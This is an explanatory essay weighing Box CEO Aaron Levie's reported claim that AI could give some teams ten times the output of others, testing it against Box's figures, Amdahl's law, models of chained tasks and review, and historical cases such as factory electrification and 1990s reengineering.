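# Aaron Levie's claim that AI could open a tenfold productivity gap between teams

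## What did Aaron Levie say, and on what basis?

Aaron Levie is the chief executive of Box, a Californian software company that stores and manages documents for other businesses. On 25 November 2026, International Business Times UK, a news website, reported his claim that teams using AI effectively could produce up to ten times the output of their colleagues. AI tools plainly speed up some tasks, but executives and economists disagree about how much more a whole team delivers as a result. They also disagree about whether the gain goes to everyone who buys the tools or mostly to those who rebuild their work around them.

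Levie holds that the productivity gain goes mostly to teams that rebuild their workflows around AI. IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026) presents his claim as a warning that early adopters will pull ahead. The outlet's summary adds the condition that teams "effectively redesign workflows around AI" and says that "wider economic benefits remain uncertain". The doubt about the wider economy is IBTimes UK's, since it appears in the summary and not in a quotation from Levie.

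Levie's earlier comments on the wider economy were mostly about how slowly AI's effects would spread. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he said "not so fast" to people who expected the upheaval in technology companies to spread at once to the rest of corporate America. *The real economy hasn't felt AI yet*, a blog post from Browserbase, which sells tools for AI agents, gives his estimate that other companies will need five to ten years to catch up. That view is compatible with expecting very large benefits eventually.

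The November figure comes from a journalist's paraphrase. No post, talk or interview has surfaced in which Levie gives it himself, and there is no known sample of teams, unit of output or period of measurement behind it. It may be a forecast, or an impression of what Box's own engineers can do. Levie's earlier statements are the best guide to what he meant, and they are more specific than the headline.

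### The terms

Levie's argument depends on the difference between chat assistants and AI agents. A chat assistant answers one request at a time, and a person does the rest of the work. An analyst writing a memo, for example, asks for a summary, reads it, corrects it and pastes it in. An AI agent uses tools and files to carry out a task of many steps with little human input. Asked to write the same memo, it would search the company's folders, draft the text, compare the figures with a spreadsheet and return a finished file for the analyst to check.

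A workflow is the sequence of steps, handoffs and approvals that gets a piece of work done. For a new software feature, the steps might be a written request, coding, review by a second engineer, tests, a security check and release. Workflow redesign means changing those steps and who does them. A company that gives its engineers a chat assistant but leaves every step unchanged has added AI to the workflow without redesigning it.

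The bottleneck is the step that limits how fast the whole process can go. If the security staff can clear four features a month, the team releases at most four a month, however quickly its engineers write code. The review, the tests and the security check are all forms of verification, which means checking that work is correct and fit for use.

Output is the finished work a team delivers. For the software team, that means features delivered to customers. Lines of code and drafts are intermediate products, and a team can make far more of them without delivering more finished work. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined, including capital and spending on AI. A productivity gap is the ratio of one team or firm's productivity to that of another doing similar work.

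### Three ambiguities in "ten times"

"Up to" makes ten the maximum, so a manager cannot tell from the reported wording how much an ordinary team would gain. The claim would be true if, out of a hundred equal teams, one multiplied its output by ten and the other ninety-nine gained 30%. Average output would then be a little under 1.4 times what it was before. The claim would also be true if half the teams reached ten.

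It is also unclear what the tenfold figure is measured against. The opening sentence of the IBTimes UK article compares teams with their colleagues, which makes it a gap between teams. The summary refers only to "10 times more output", which could equally mean a gain over the same team's past output. The two measures differ if the other team's output also changes. Suppose two teams each deliver 10 features a quarter. One redesigns its workflow and reaches 50, a fivefold gain. If the other buys chat assistants and reaches 13, the first team delivers 3.8 times as much as the second. For a tenfold gap, the first team would have to deliver 130 features, thirteen times its old output.

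Differences that existed before AI can reduce the gain needed to produce a tenfold gap. If the first team was already twice as productive as the second, a fivefold gain would make it ten times as productive, provided the second team did not improve. So finding that one team produces ten times as much as another does not show how much AI contributed. The more productive team may have had better engineers, an easier product or less old code to maintain.

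The reported claim uses the word "output", which ought to mean finished work, but without the original statement nobody can tell whether Levie was counting releases, tasks or something looser. A marketing team with agents can produce ten times as many draft advertisements, but whether it runs ten times as many campaigns depends on approval, budget and the number of customers worth reaching. Levie himself has warned about confusing these measures, in an example about contracts discussed below.

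Even if a team's finished output did rise tenfold, its efficiency might not rise as much, because agents cost money. A team might spend $100,000 a month on labour and then add another $100,000 a month for AI. If it delivers ten times as much in the same hours, its labour productivity rises tenfold, but its output per dollar of labour and AI combined rises fivefold. These amounts are illustrative and don't come from Box, but Levie's remarks in June showed that he is thinking about the cost of AI.

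### What Levie had said before

The clearest statement of his theory is in *Why AI agent adopters will leave chat users behind*, an undated article on Box's blog. Levie describes "two different worlds of AI adoption". He argues that chat "maxes out at double-digit productivity gains" because a person can type and read only so fast, while agents that run in the background, many at once, can deliver "multiples". A double-digit gain is at most 99%, so on this account a team with chat assistants can't double its output, but a team with agents can more than double it. He adds that agents are harder to adopt than chat "because it requires a change in workflow", so the November report's condition that teams must redesign their work was already part of his case.

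Box's own survey figures support the theory much less than the article suggests. As validation, Box cites its finding that companies with productivity improvements above 25% are significantly more likely to use advanced agent systems than companies with minimal gains. This is only a correlation, and companies that were already better run might both adopt agents sooner and report larger gains. The threshold is also an odd choice, because 25% is well within the range Levie assigns to chat, and a company could exceed it without coming close to doubling its productivity.

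A second Box article, *The expertise paradox*, puts the average productivity lift among early adopters at 37%, whereas a tenfold gain would be a lift of 900%. The average could hide a few much larger gains, and some early adopters may have had little more than chat. Still, this is Box's own research on the companies that moved first, and the average gain is about the size Levie expects from the weaker tool.

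The number ten appears in a third undated piece, Box's *Want to transform with AI*. In it, Levie predicts that the pattern seen in coding will spread to most other fields over time, and one of his examples is the ability to generate "10x more marketing output". That example describes volume, not how much of the extra marketing a company could use or whether it would bring in more customers.

*Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'* (Angelo, 2026) quotes a May 2026 post on the social network X in which Levie called chief executives "uniquely prone to AI psychosis". By this he meant a bout of exaggerated belief in what AI can do. He thought executives were prone to it because they are "sufficiently distant from the last mile of work", the stage at which someone turns a promising result into a usable one. An executive tries a tool, sees it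 succeed and overlooks "the next 10 or 20 things that have to happen". In the terms set out above, the executive mistakes an intermediate product for output. Levie's example was a person who proudly generates a contract when nobody has verified the terms before it goes to the other side or connected the system to the company's past contracts.

Of Levie's earlier statements, the closest to the November claim came on 12 June 2026, in an interview with Michael Krigsman for CXOTalk, a series for technology executives. In the transcript, CXOTalk's *Box CEO Aaron Levie*, he describes large engineering projects that used to take six months to two years and asks whether agents could cut a one-year project to two months. He answers that the promise "is now reality" in substance, and that Box and its customers see it every day. He adds that they might be able to do "3, 5, 10 times more work than we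 were able to do before", or to do the work 3, 5 or 10 times faster.

This differs from the November report in three ways. Ten is the top of a range that starts at three. The comparison is with Box's own past, so the figure describes a gain and doesn't measure how far one team is ahead of another. Levie was also talking about software engineering, while the IBTimes UK headline and summary refer to teams in general. In the same interview, he called the rest of office work much harder for agents, partly because there is no test for whether a contract is right, as there is for whether code runs. He expected the spread to other work to take "years and years".

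Levie also describes two different kinds of gain. A company that runs ten year-long projects at once delivers ten times as much in a year, but customers don't get any of it sooner. A company that finishes a year-long project in two months is six times faster on that project, but it delivers six times as much over the year only if it has five more projects worth doing.

In the interview, Levie estimated that 60 to 80% of engineering time goes into work that is necessary but does not set a product apart, such as moving to a newer version of a software library or testing unusual cases. He argued that agents could do most of it while people plan, steer and review. We can use this estimate to roughly check his productivity claim. If agents did all of that work without taking any human time, and everything else took as long as before, a project would need 20 to 40% of the former hours, and the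 engineers would work 2.5 to 5 times as fast. Cutting a year to two months, a sixfold gain, requires saving 83% of the time, and a tenfold gain requires saving 90%. So the upper end of Levie's range holds only if agents also save a good deal of time on the work he leaves to people, and if supervising them takes very little. That is possible with stronger models, but it is an assumption beyond the one he spelled out.

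Levie gave no measurement for any of this. *Box CEO Aaron Levie* (2026), a second transcript of the interview on the site CEOInterviews.AI, lists the figures he mentioned, and only the range from 3 to 10 describes a gain in output. When a viewer asked how Box measures the value it gets from AI, Levie replied that doing so was "no harder or easier" with AI than at any other time, according to CXOTalk's *Why Enterprise AI Agents Lag Outside Engineering*. If measuring the gain is no harder than usual, Box could support the claim by publishing a before-and-after comparison for a few engineering teams, with the features released, the hours worked and the faults found later.

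Two pieces of advice Levie gave in the same conversation make his claim hard for outsiders to test. When companies report no real return from agents, he suspects they have not pushed the tools hard enough. When an ambitious project fails, he tells them to try again six months later with newer models. Both may be sound management, and models did improve quickly enough in 2026 to make a second attempt worthwhile. He said that the day before the interview, Box had seen Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, do something that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could not. But a believer can blame any disappointing result on timid use or on trying too early, so no result would count against the tenfold figure.

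Levie told Krigsman that a chief executive is further from a company's real work than anyone except perhaps its board, and that applies to Levie too. He admitted to a spell of AI psychosis that lasted perhaps a couple of weeks and tends to come back when a new model appears, such as Fable. His remedy is to use the tools so heavily that their faults become obvious, and he says he uses them as much as any chief executive does, for prototypes, market research and customer analysis. That makes him better informed than many of his peers, but he isn't there when an engineer spends the afternoon on a fault in code that an agent wrote. He depends on other people's reports of such work, and he has not published them.

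### Box's stake in the claim

Levie founded Box in 2005 with Dylan Smith, its chief financial officer. According to CXOTalk, 68% of Fortune 500 companies are Box customers. He can therefore see AI projects in many kinds of business, but he also has a commercial interest in selling to those businesses.

Investors had worried for much of 2026 that agents would make companies like Box unnecessary, because they expected fewer people to need traditional software once workers could tell an agent what to do. Wheatley (2026), in *Momentum in agentic AI powers Box to a comfortable earnings and revenue beat*, reports that Box responded by presenting itself as the place where agents find and use a business's documents. In November, Box announced a data retrieval engine for agents, developed with Nvidia, and Box Architect, a tool that lets customers build agent workflows from instructions in ordinary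 language. Companies that accept Levie's case for redesign are likely buyers of both products.

Levie told Krigsman that he could look at a company's IT systems and say what it would get from agents, because agents are only as good as the data they can reach. Box's business is to hold such data and control access to it. Engineers and managers with nothing to sell could well agree with him about data, but Box is paid to remove the obstacle he stresses most. According to the blog article on chat users, those who stay with chat are "quickly missing their window of opportunity". That is a sales message, and the figures that come with it deserve the scrutiny usually given to figures in sales material.

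Box's accounts give limited evidence of how far the gains have reached its own business. In the quarter to 31 October 2026, Wheatley reports, revenue rose 11% from a year earlier to $333 million, and net income rose from $12.1 million to $30.5 million. Contracted future revenue grew 15% to $1.7 billion. Levie said of the quarter's growth, "It was all driven by enterprise AI", by which he meant customers' demand for a platform to process their data. That is evidence that AI helps Box sell, but it has little bearing on how much more each Box employee gets done.

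Box's revenue growth also did not speed up while Levie was describing severalfold productivity gains in engineering. Box (2026) again reported an 11% rise in revenue for the quarter to 30 April. EconoTimes' *Box Sets Annual Earnings And Revenue Outlook Above Estimates After Q3 Beat* (2026) gives the company's revenue forecast for the following quarter as $338 million, slightly above what analysts expected and 1.5% above the quarter just ended.

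Box became slightly more cost-efficient. Its adjusted operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs other than items such as stock compensation, rose from 28.6% to 30.2% over the year. Those costs fell from 71.4 to 69.8 cents per dollar of revenue, so each dollar of cost brought in about 2% more revenue. Box was also hiring. In June, The News International's *Box CEO says AI is driving hiring, not layoffs* (2026) reported that Box's headcount was on track to pass 3,000. If the workforce grew over the same twelve months, revenue per employee rose by less than 11%.

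None of these numbers measures labour productivity, so they cannot rule out a tenfold gain in engineering. Engineers are only part of Box's workforce. Levie says the company uses its extra capacity for "a much more significant product roadmap", meaning more software, and new features may take years to bring in new subscriptions or may only keep existing customers from leaving. A team could release several times as many features while revenue grew at 11%. But the increase in features would then be a poor guide to the increase in anything customers pay for, and Box has not published how many features it releases.

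## How could a redesigned workflow multiply a team's output by ten?

Levie contrasts chat, which is limited by typing and reading speed, with agents that run in parallel. This contrast is specific enough to check with arithmetic.

### From typing speed to checking speed

A chat assistant speeds up one part of the work, but one person still has to make each request and check each reply. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to write a section of a memo alone, and 18 minutes to ask the assistant for it, read the reply and correct it. That makes the analyst 1.7 times as fast. A model that replied twice as quickly would save a few more seconds. A more accurate model would need less correcting, but the analyst would still have to ask and read.

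A person who gives a task to an agent only has to write the instructions and check the result. Suppose the instructions take 5 minutes, the agent takes 60, the check takes 10, and the same task would take an hour by hand. Someone who runs one agent and waits for it finishes a task every 75 minutes, which is slower than working by hand. Someone who staggers five agents is always either instructing or checking, and finishes four tasks an hour. A sixth agent adds nothing, because the person has no time left to instruct it or check its work. Finishing more than four tasks an hour requires reducing the 15 minutes the person spends on each, and a tenfold gain requires reducing it to 6.

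*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how engineers at OpenAI ran into this limit. Three engineers, later seven, built an internal product over five months without writing any code by hand. As the agents produced more code, "our bottleneck became human QA [quality assurance] capacity". The team responded by giving almost all review to other agents and making human review optional.

Most users have run few agents at once. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, a study by the software vendor Jellyfish, covers 30 days of activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It found that 84% of users never had more than two agents running at once, and that only 6.1% of active time involved more than one. Limited attention could explain this, but so could inexperience or a tight budget. The data exclude helper agents that an agent starts by itself.

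METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) offers a little evidence that running more agents helps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. The person with the largest estimated time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. With only seven people, the larger saving could easily be due to who they were or which tasks they chose.

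Even when checking is quick, somebody has to decide what the agent should do. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, people decide what to build and the agent decides how. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) simulates tasks in which the agent can't predict 30% of the decisions from what it already knows. In the simulation, a more capable agent cuts human effort by 57%, and more than four fifths of the remaining effort goes into instructing it. Liang chose the inputs rather than measuring them, but the simulation shows why faster checking alone may not be enough.

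Liang concludes that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task until agents can do all of it. That still allows a tenfold gain. Doubling the work would double the human time, but each piece could take a tenth of the time it used to.

### Amdahl's law

The general rule comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that computers with many processors would disappoint, because some of their work has to happen in sequence. About 40% of the instructions that computers carried out were "housekeeping", such as moving data around. Designers might halve that share, he thought, but even then a machine could handle at most five to seven times as much work. His paper has no equation, but engineers now write the argument as Amdahl's law:

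overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes tasks that used to take half of a team's working time ten times as fast, the team as a whole works 1.8 times as fast. If those tasks used to take 90% of the time, the team works 5.3 times as fast.

For a tenfold gain, p must be at least 0.9 however fast the AI is, because the remaining tenth of the work still takes as long as before. At exactly 0.9, the AI would have to be infinitely fast. If it does its share 100 times as fast, that share must make up 91% of the original time. If it is only 20 times as fast, the share must be 95%. Levie's estimate that 60 to 80% of engineering time is routine falls below these thresholds, which is why the gain calculated above was only 2.5 to 5 times.

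### A ten-hour job

In an example with invented numbers, a job takes 10 hours of working time: 6 for drafting, 2 for handoffs between people and 2 for review.

| Change to the workflow | Drafting | Handoffs | Review | Total hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Drafting ten times as fast | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Handoffs and review cut to a tenth | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
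| Both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |

Combining the two changes raises output much more than their separate gains suggest, since 2.2 times 1.6 is only about 3.4. Handoffs and review take 40% of the original job but 87% of what is left once AI speeds up the drafting, so cutting them then saves a much larger share of the time. This is the strongest argument for Levie's condition that teams must redesign their work, because even instant drafting would leave this team with 4 hours of other work and a 2.5-fold gain.

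Handoffs take working time partly because each receiving worker has to "reconstruct prior work", as *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* puts it. An engineer who picks up a colleague's half-finished feature has to first find out what the colleague did and why. If one person with agents handles the design, the code and the tests, there are fewer handoffs.

Teams can also start checks earlier. Box gives the example of LPL Financial, an American wealth management firm that has to check its advisers' advertisements against industry rules. Basic AI tools flagged some harmless advertisements, which could then sit in a queue until a person looked at them. LPL now runs compliance agents while people prepare the material, so fewer false alarms reach a reviewer. Box gives no figures for the time saved.

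Shortening a queue, however, doesn't necessarily reduce the work. If an advertisement waits two days for a ten-minute review, removing both the wait and the review delivers it two days sooner but frees only ten minutes of work. The 2 hours of handoffs in the table are working time. If they were waiting time, cutting them would make the job faster without raising labour productivity.

### One check for several steps

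Teams can reduce review by letting an agent complete several steps before anyone checks its work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call such a run of steps a chain. In their example, an agent fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report, and a data scientist checks only the report. If the agent fails, the data scientist has it try again. The expected human time is the time for one check divided by the probability that the whole run succeeds.

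In one worked example, a job has three steps that would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives the AI only the last one, and the job takes 35.4 units instead of 39. If it gives the AI all three, a run succeeds only about once in four attempts. But each check takes only 4 units, so the expected total is 15.6 units, including failed runs. Productivity rises by a factor of 2.5 rather than 1.1, even though the AI is poor at the middle step.

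The order of the steps matters too. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, AI does two steps fairly well. It is worth using if those steps are next to each other, because one check covers both, but not if they are separated by steps it does badly. Gains can therefore come in jumps, with little benefit from better AI until it is worth using for a longer chain of steps.

*Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result for a different reason. Workers learn from doing related tasks, so they keep doing some that a machine could take over. Automating the first few of these related tasks adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more. On either account, a team that automates a few scattered steps could gain very little from the same tools that transform another team's work.

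The calculation for chains generously assumes that the final check catches every failure, that a long run takes no longer to check than a short one, and that repeated attempts by the AI cost nothing. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining would still save time if longer runs took somewhat longer to check. The assumption that the check catches every failure is harder to drop. A well-written report can rest on the wrong data, and a reader who sees only the report may not notice.

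### When less review costs more

In the ten-hour job, the redesigned team saves 1.8 hours by cutting review from 2 hours to 0.2. With the full review, the job would take 2.8 hours and the gain would be 3.6-fold. The increase from 3.6-fold to tenfold therefore depends on checking less, and it is real only if errors stay rare or do little harm.

Errors that the short review catches moderately reduce the gain. If the team has to redo one attempt in five from the start, the expected time per job rises from 1 hour to 1.25, and the gain falls from tenfold to eightfold. If half of all attempts fail, the gain is fivefold.

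Errors that reach the customer can take much longer to fix. Suppose one job in ten contains a fault that the old review would have caught and that now takes 10 hours to repair. That adds an average of one hour to every job and halves the gain from tenfold to fivefold. A 100-hour fault in one job in a hundred has the same effect. If repairing the extra faults takes more than 1.8 hours per job on average, the team would have done better to keep the full review.

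The right amount of review depends on the work. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares a lone developer whose product has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The developer can fix most faults when they appear, but a single fault may cause the team to lose data or spend days on repairs. *Organizing Intelligence* (Gonzalez, 2026), a research primer from Google DeepMind, adds that people kept entirely out of the process may lose the knowledge they need when a system fails, which would slow repairs.

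Reliability matters more in long tasks because small risks accumulate. Liang calculates that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error. To keep an 80% chance of no errors between checks, a person would have to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% per step, Liang's formula allows 223 steps between checks. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore cuts the number of checks to about a tenth, so better agents could in principle reduce review by as much as the ten-hour example requires.

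A company can also review selectively. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops a rule for releasing some AI answers and sending other tasks to human experts, with a statistical guarantee that the results meet a quality requirement. In the ten-hour example, suppose the team can tell in advance which one job in ten people should do the old way. The average time per job is then 1.9 hours, a 5.3-fold gain. This matches Amdahl's law for p = 0.9 and s = 10, because a tenth of the work is still done at the old speed.

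Some reviews may not improve the work. The newsletter article *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a Yale randomised trial with more than 500 professionals. Stronger models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared once people reviewed it, and reviewers often edited good work back towards the average. A team that dropped such reviews would save time without losing quality, but it would first have to identify them, which it can't do by counting the hours spent on review.

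### Doing more work instead of the same work faster

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors ran three programs more than 1,000 times as fast as a single processor would have. Between 0.4 and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so on a problem of fixed size Amdahl's law would have limited the programs to a speedup of about 110 to 200 times. As the problems grew, the sequential part hardly grew.

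METR uses the same reasoning in an example about one of its researchers, who spends 4 hours a day coding with an agent, at four times the old speed, and 4 hours in meetings. Without the agent, the same work would take 20 hours, 16 of coding and 4 of meetings, so the researcher is 2.5 times as productive. Amdahl's law gives 1.6 for someone who used to spend half the day coding and still does the same work as before. The researcher reaches 2.5 by using the freed time to write more code. To reach ten with half of each day in meetings, the researcher would have to code 19 times as fast as without the agent.

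This way around Amdahl's limit has two weaknesses for a team. Meetings and approvals tend to increase with the number of projects, unlike the sequential part of Gustafson's programs. The additional work may also be worth less. When one METR employee looked back over eight completed code changes, 3.5 were work the employee would not have done without AI.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review. According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the elasticity between AI-generated code and human review is 0.25, which is low. For illustration, if a standard production formula gives the two equal weight, ten times as much code with the same amount of review would raise output by only 26%.

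METR researcher Kwa (2026) gets a higher figure for AI research at Anthropic, where each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the new code is as useful as the old, Kwa's simplest model gives a 2.8-fold rise in the researcher's total output, the square root of eight. By the same formula, a tenfold rise in output would need a hundred times as much code.

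Kwa argues that researchers could not have used eight times as much code if every piece needed a fixed amount of other work. But he thinks it plausible that some of the new code is wordier or barely useful, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The two estimates also differ in scope, because Kwa compares coding with all of a researcher's other work, not just review. In both models, a tenfold increase in code produces far less than a tenfold increase in output.

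### The O-ring argument

The remaining human steps matter because they take time and because a mistake in one of them can spoil everything else. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) names this idea after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its model, each task's quality is the share of the product's full value that remains after that task, and these shares multiply. Ten tasks at 95% each leave about 60% of the full value, and ten at 99% leave about 90%. A firm can't make up for one bad task by doing more of another.

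Because the quality of each task multiplies that of the others, the remaining human steps become more valuable as automation improves the rest. Suppose a person does the last of the ten tasks and could raise its quality from 95% to 99%. If the other nine are at 95%, this adds 2.5% of the product's full value. If AI has brought the other nine to 99%, it adds 3.7%. If the team also delivers ten times as many products, the same improvement is worth more than fourteen times as much as before. Kremer also finds that when work is done in stages, firms should put their most reliable workers at the end, where a mistake wastes the most earlier effort. For a team with agents, the last stage is often checking the finished work.

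Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automation gives people more time for the tasks they keep. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model, in which a worker divides h hours equally among n tasks and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If machines take over k tasks, each of the others gets h/(n − k) hours instead of h/n. With four tasks, automating two doubles the time for each of the other two. If the machines match the worker's old quality, output quadruples, because the two doublings multiply. Output rises even if the machines do their tasks only slightly more than half as well as the worker did.

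This could produce very large gains, but it assumes that quality keeps rising as people spend more time on a task. Kremer's measure of quality stops at 100%, so a reviewer who already catches 95% of faults can improve by at most five percentage points, even by taking twice as long. The assumption is more reasonable for deciding which product to build, where an extra week of talking to customers might lead to an idea worth several times as much. That gain would show up in the value of what a team delivers, but not in the number of features.

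The O-ring argument also gives a reason why teams with identical agents could differ widely in productivity. In the ten-hour example, a team whose reviewers catch every fault in 0.2 hours finishes a job in an hour. A team whose reviewers work just as quickly but miss one 10-hour fault in every ten jobs needs two hours per job on average. The first team is twice as productive solely because its reviewers do the few remaining minutes of human work better.

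## What evidence shows that reorganising work brings the gain?

In the models of chained tasks, a company may gain little from AI until it hands it a whole sequence of steps. Demirer and colleagues expect the larger effects of generative AI to come from reorganising production, probably later than the gains on single tasks. This is a forecast, but factories went through a comparable change a century ago, when they switched from steam to electricity.

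### Electric motors

By 1990, companies had spent heavily on computers, but economists could find little effect in the productivity figures. In his essay "The Dynamo and the Computer", published that year, the economic historian Paul David argued that factories had waited just as long to benefit from electric motors.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that electric motors replaced. A nineteenth-century factory usually took all its power from one water wheel or steam engine, which turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

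Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, ran 1,200 looms from a single motor. Other factories divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving reduced total costs by less than 1%.

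The larger gain came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials travelled a shorter distance. They could also move one machine without stopping the others. With the shafts gone, overhead cranes could reach any part of the building. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the owners' own estimates, and satisfied owners were probably keener to report them.

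Most factories took decades to get that far. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the productivity surge to the last decade of that period. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The surge began about 36 years after the first motors.

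David, quoted in the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, blamed the delay largely on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". An owner with a sound building full of shafts had little reason to pull it down. In the 1920s, many companies had the money to build new factories, and could build single-storey ones designed around unit drive.

But new floor plans were only part of the cause. Electricity had become much cheaper after 1914. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% faster than prices over about a decade, which gave owners a strong reason to save labour. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification combined with this change in the labour market. Even so, output per hour in manufacturing rose only about 1.7-fold between 1919 and 1929, according to the figures in Devine. That average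 is far below tenfold, though some factories must have gained more.

Records from individual factories give better evidence that electrification itself raised productivity. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) studies manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. More productive mills might have been quicker to electrify, so Damron followed the same mills over time. Those that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Extra capital and energy explained little of the rise in output per worker, and neither better products nor night shifts accounted for it. Reorganisation may explain the rise, but the state's records don't show how factories arranged their machines.

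Damron also found practical reasons for the delay. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydropower plant also helped, but only within 30 kilometres. A company that wants to change an approval step today doesn't need a new building or a power line. The history of electrification therefore supports the view that companies gain more when they reorganise, but it is a poor guide to how long reorganising will take.

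### Reengineering in the 1990s

Michael Hammer, a management consultant and former computer science professor, made a similar case about computers in 1990. In his Harvard Business Review article "Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate", he told companies to design new processes instead of using computers to speed up old ones.

Hammer's best-known example was Ford's accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people in North America. Clerks compared each purchase order with a delivery record and an invoice, and spent much of their time on cases where the three did not match. Ford expected automating this work to cut the staff by 20%. Then its managers learned that Mazda, a smaller carmaker, did the same job with five people. Ford stopped using invoices. Buyers entered orders in a database, and a clerk at the loading dock checked each delivery against it. If the delivery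 matched an order, the clerk accepted the goods and the computer arranged payment. Where Ford introduced the new process, it needed 75% fewer people.

If the number of payments stayed the same, each remaining employee handled four times as many. The original plan would have raised that number by only a quarter. This is close to what Levie describes, because the larger gain came from removing steps rather than doing them faster. But the example covers only one department of one company, and Hammer, who chose it, sold advice on reengineering. The dock clerks took over some of the checking, so the gain for Ford as a whole was smaller than the gain for the department.

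Many companies copied the idea with less success. In their 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and James Champy estimated, unscientifically by their own account, that 50 to 70% of the organisations that tried reengineering did not get the dramatic results they wanted. The same year, Gene Hall, Jim Rosenthal and Judy Wade wrote in Harvard Business Review about companies whose overall results declined after they had greatly improved individual processes. A fourfold gain in paying invoices does little for a carmaker's profits if paying invoices was a small part of its costs.

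In a 2002 article, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared several hundred large American firms on their use of computers, the skills of their workers and the way they organised work. Computers contributed more to output in firms that also gave front-line workers broader jobs and more say in decisions, often in self-managing teams. The results suggest that computers and reorganisation are complements, meaning that each is worth more when combined with the other. But the firms had chosen their own methods, so better management could explain part of the pattern, as with Box's survey.

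### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time and money before it raises productivity, which can make a successful project look like a failure. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company of 100 people delivers 100 orders a day. It takes ten people off orders for a year to redesign the workflow, and deliveries fall to 90 a day. Measured labour productivity falls by 10%, because the company's figures count the ten people's hours but not the value of the workflow they are building. The next year, all 100 people work on orders and deliver 130 a day. On a graph, productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

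The dip in this example comes from how output was measured, since nobody counted the useful thing the ten people were making. The later rise in total factor productivity is also partly due to measurement, because the company now gets output from an asset that was never counted as an input. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace productivity gains from AI investment to an asset of this kind. They call it organisation capital, meaning the lasting knowledge a firm gains, by doing the work, of how to produce efficiently.

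American factories that adopted AI also became less productive. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used 2017 and 2021 surveys they had designed with the US Census Bureau, along with records from tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. A one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's use of AI, a sizeable difference, initially went with 1.3% lower total factor productivity. The plants also showed signs of disruption, building up stocks of half-finished goods, buying more robots and shedding workers.

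When McElheran and colleagues used a statistical method meant to separate cause from correlation, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. That estimate applies to businesses that were on the edge of adopting AI, and the researchers don't consider it typical of companies already advanced in digital technology. Businesses would need a lot of later growth to recover a loss that large.

Early adopters that survived did grow faster later. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Older plants did worse, and about half of their productivity loss came from giving up structured management practices that had worked before. This complicates the advice to redesign everything, because a company can abandon useful routines along with obsolete ones.

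These factories used AI that predated ChatGPT, mostly to make predictions about physical production, so the percentages may not apply to office teams with agents. The pattern of an early drop before any gain probably does apply, since people who redesign a workflow have less time for their usual work. A poor first year is therefore hard to interpret, because the productivity figures look the same whether it is the bottom of a J-curve or the start of a project that will never raise productivity.

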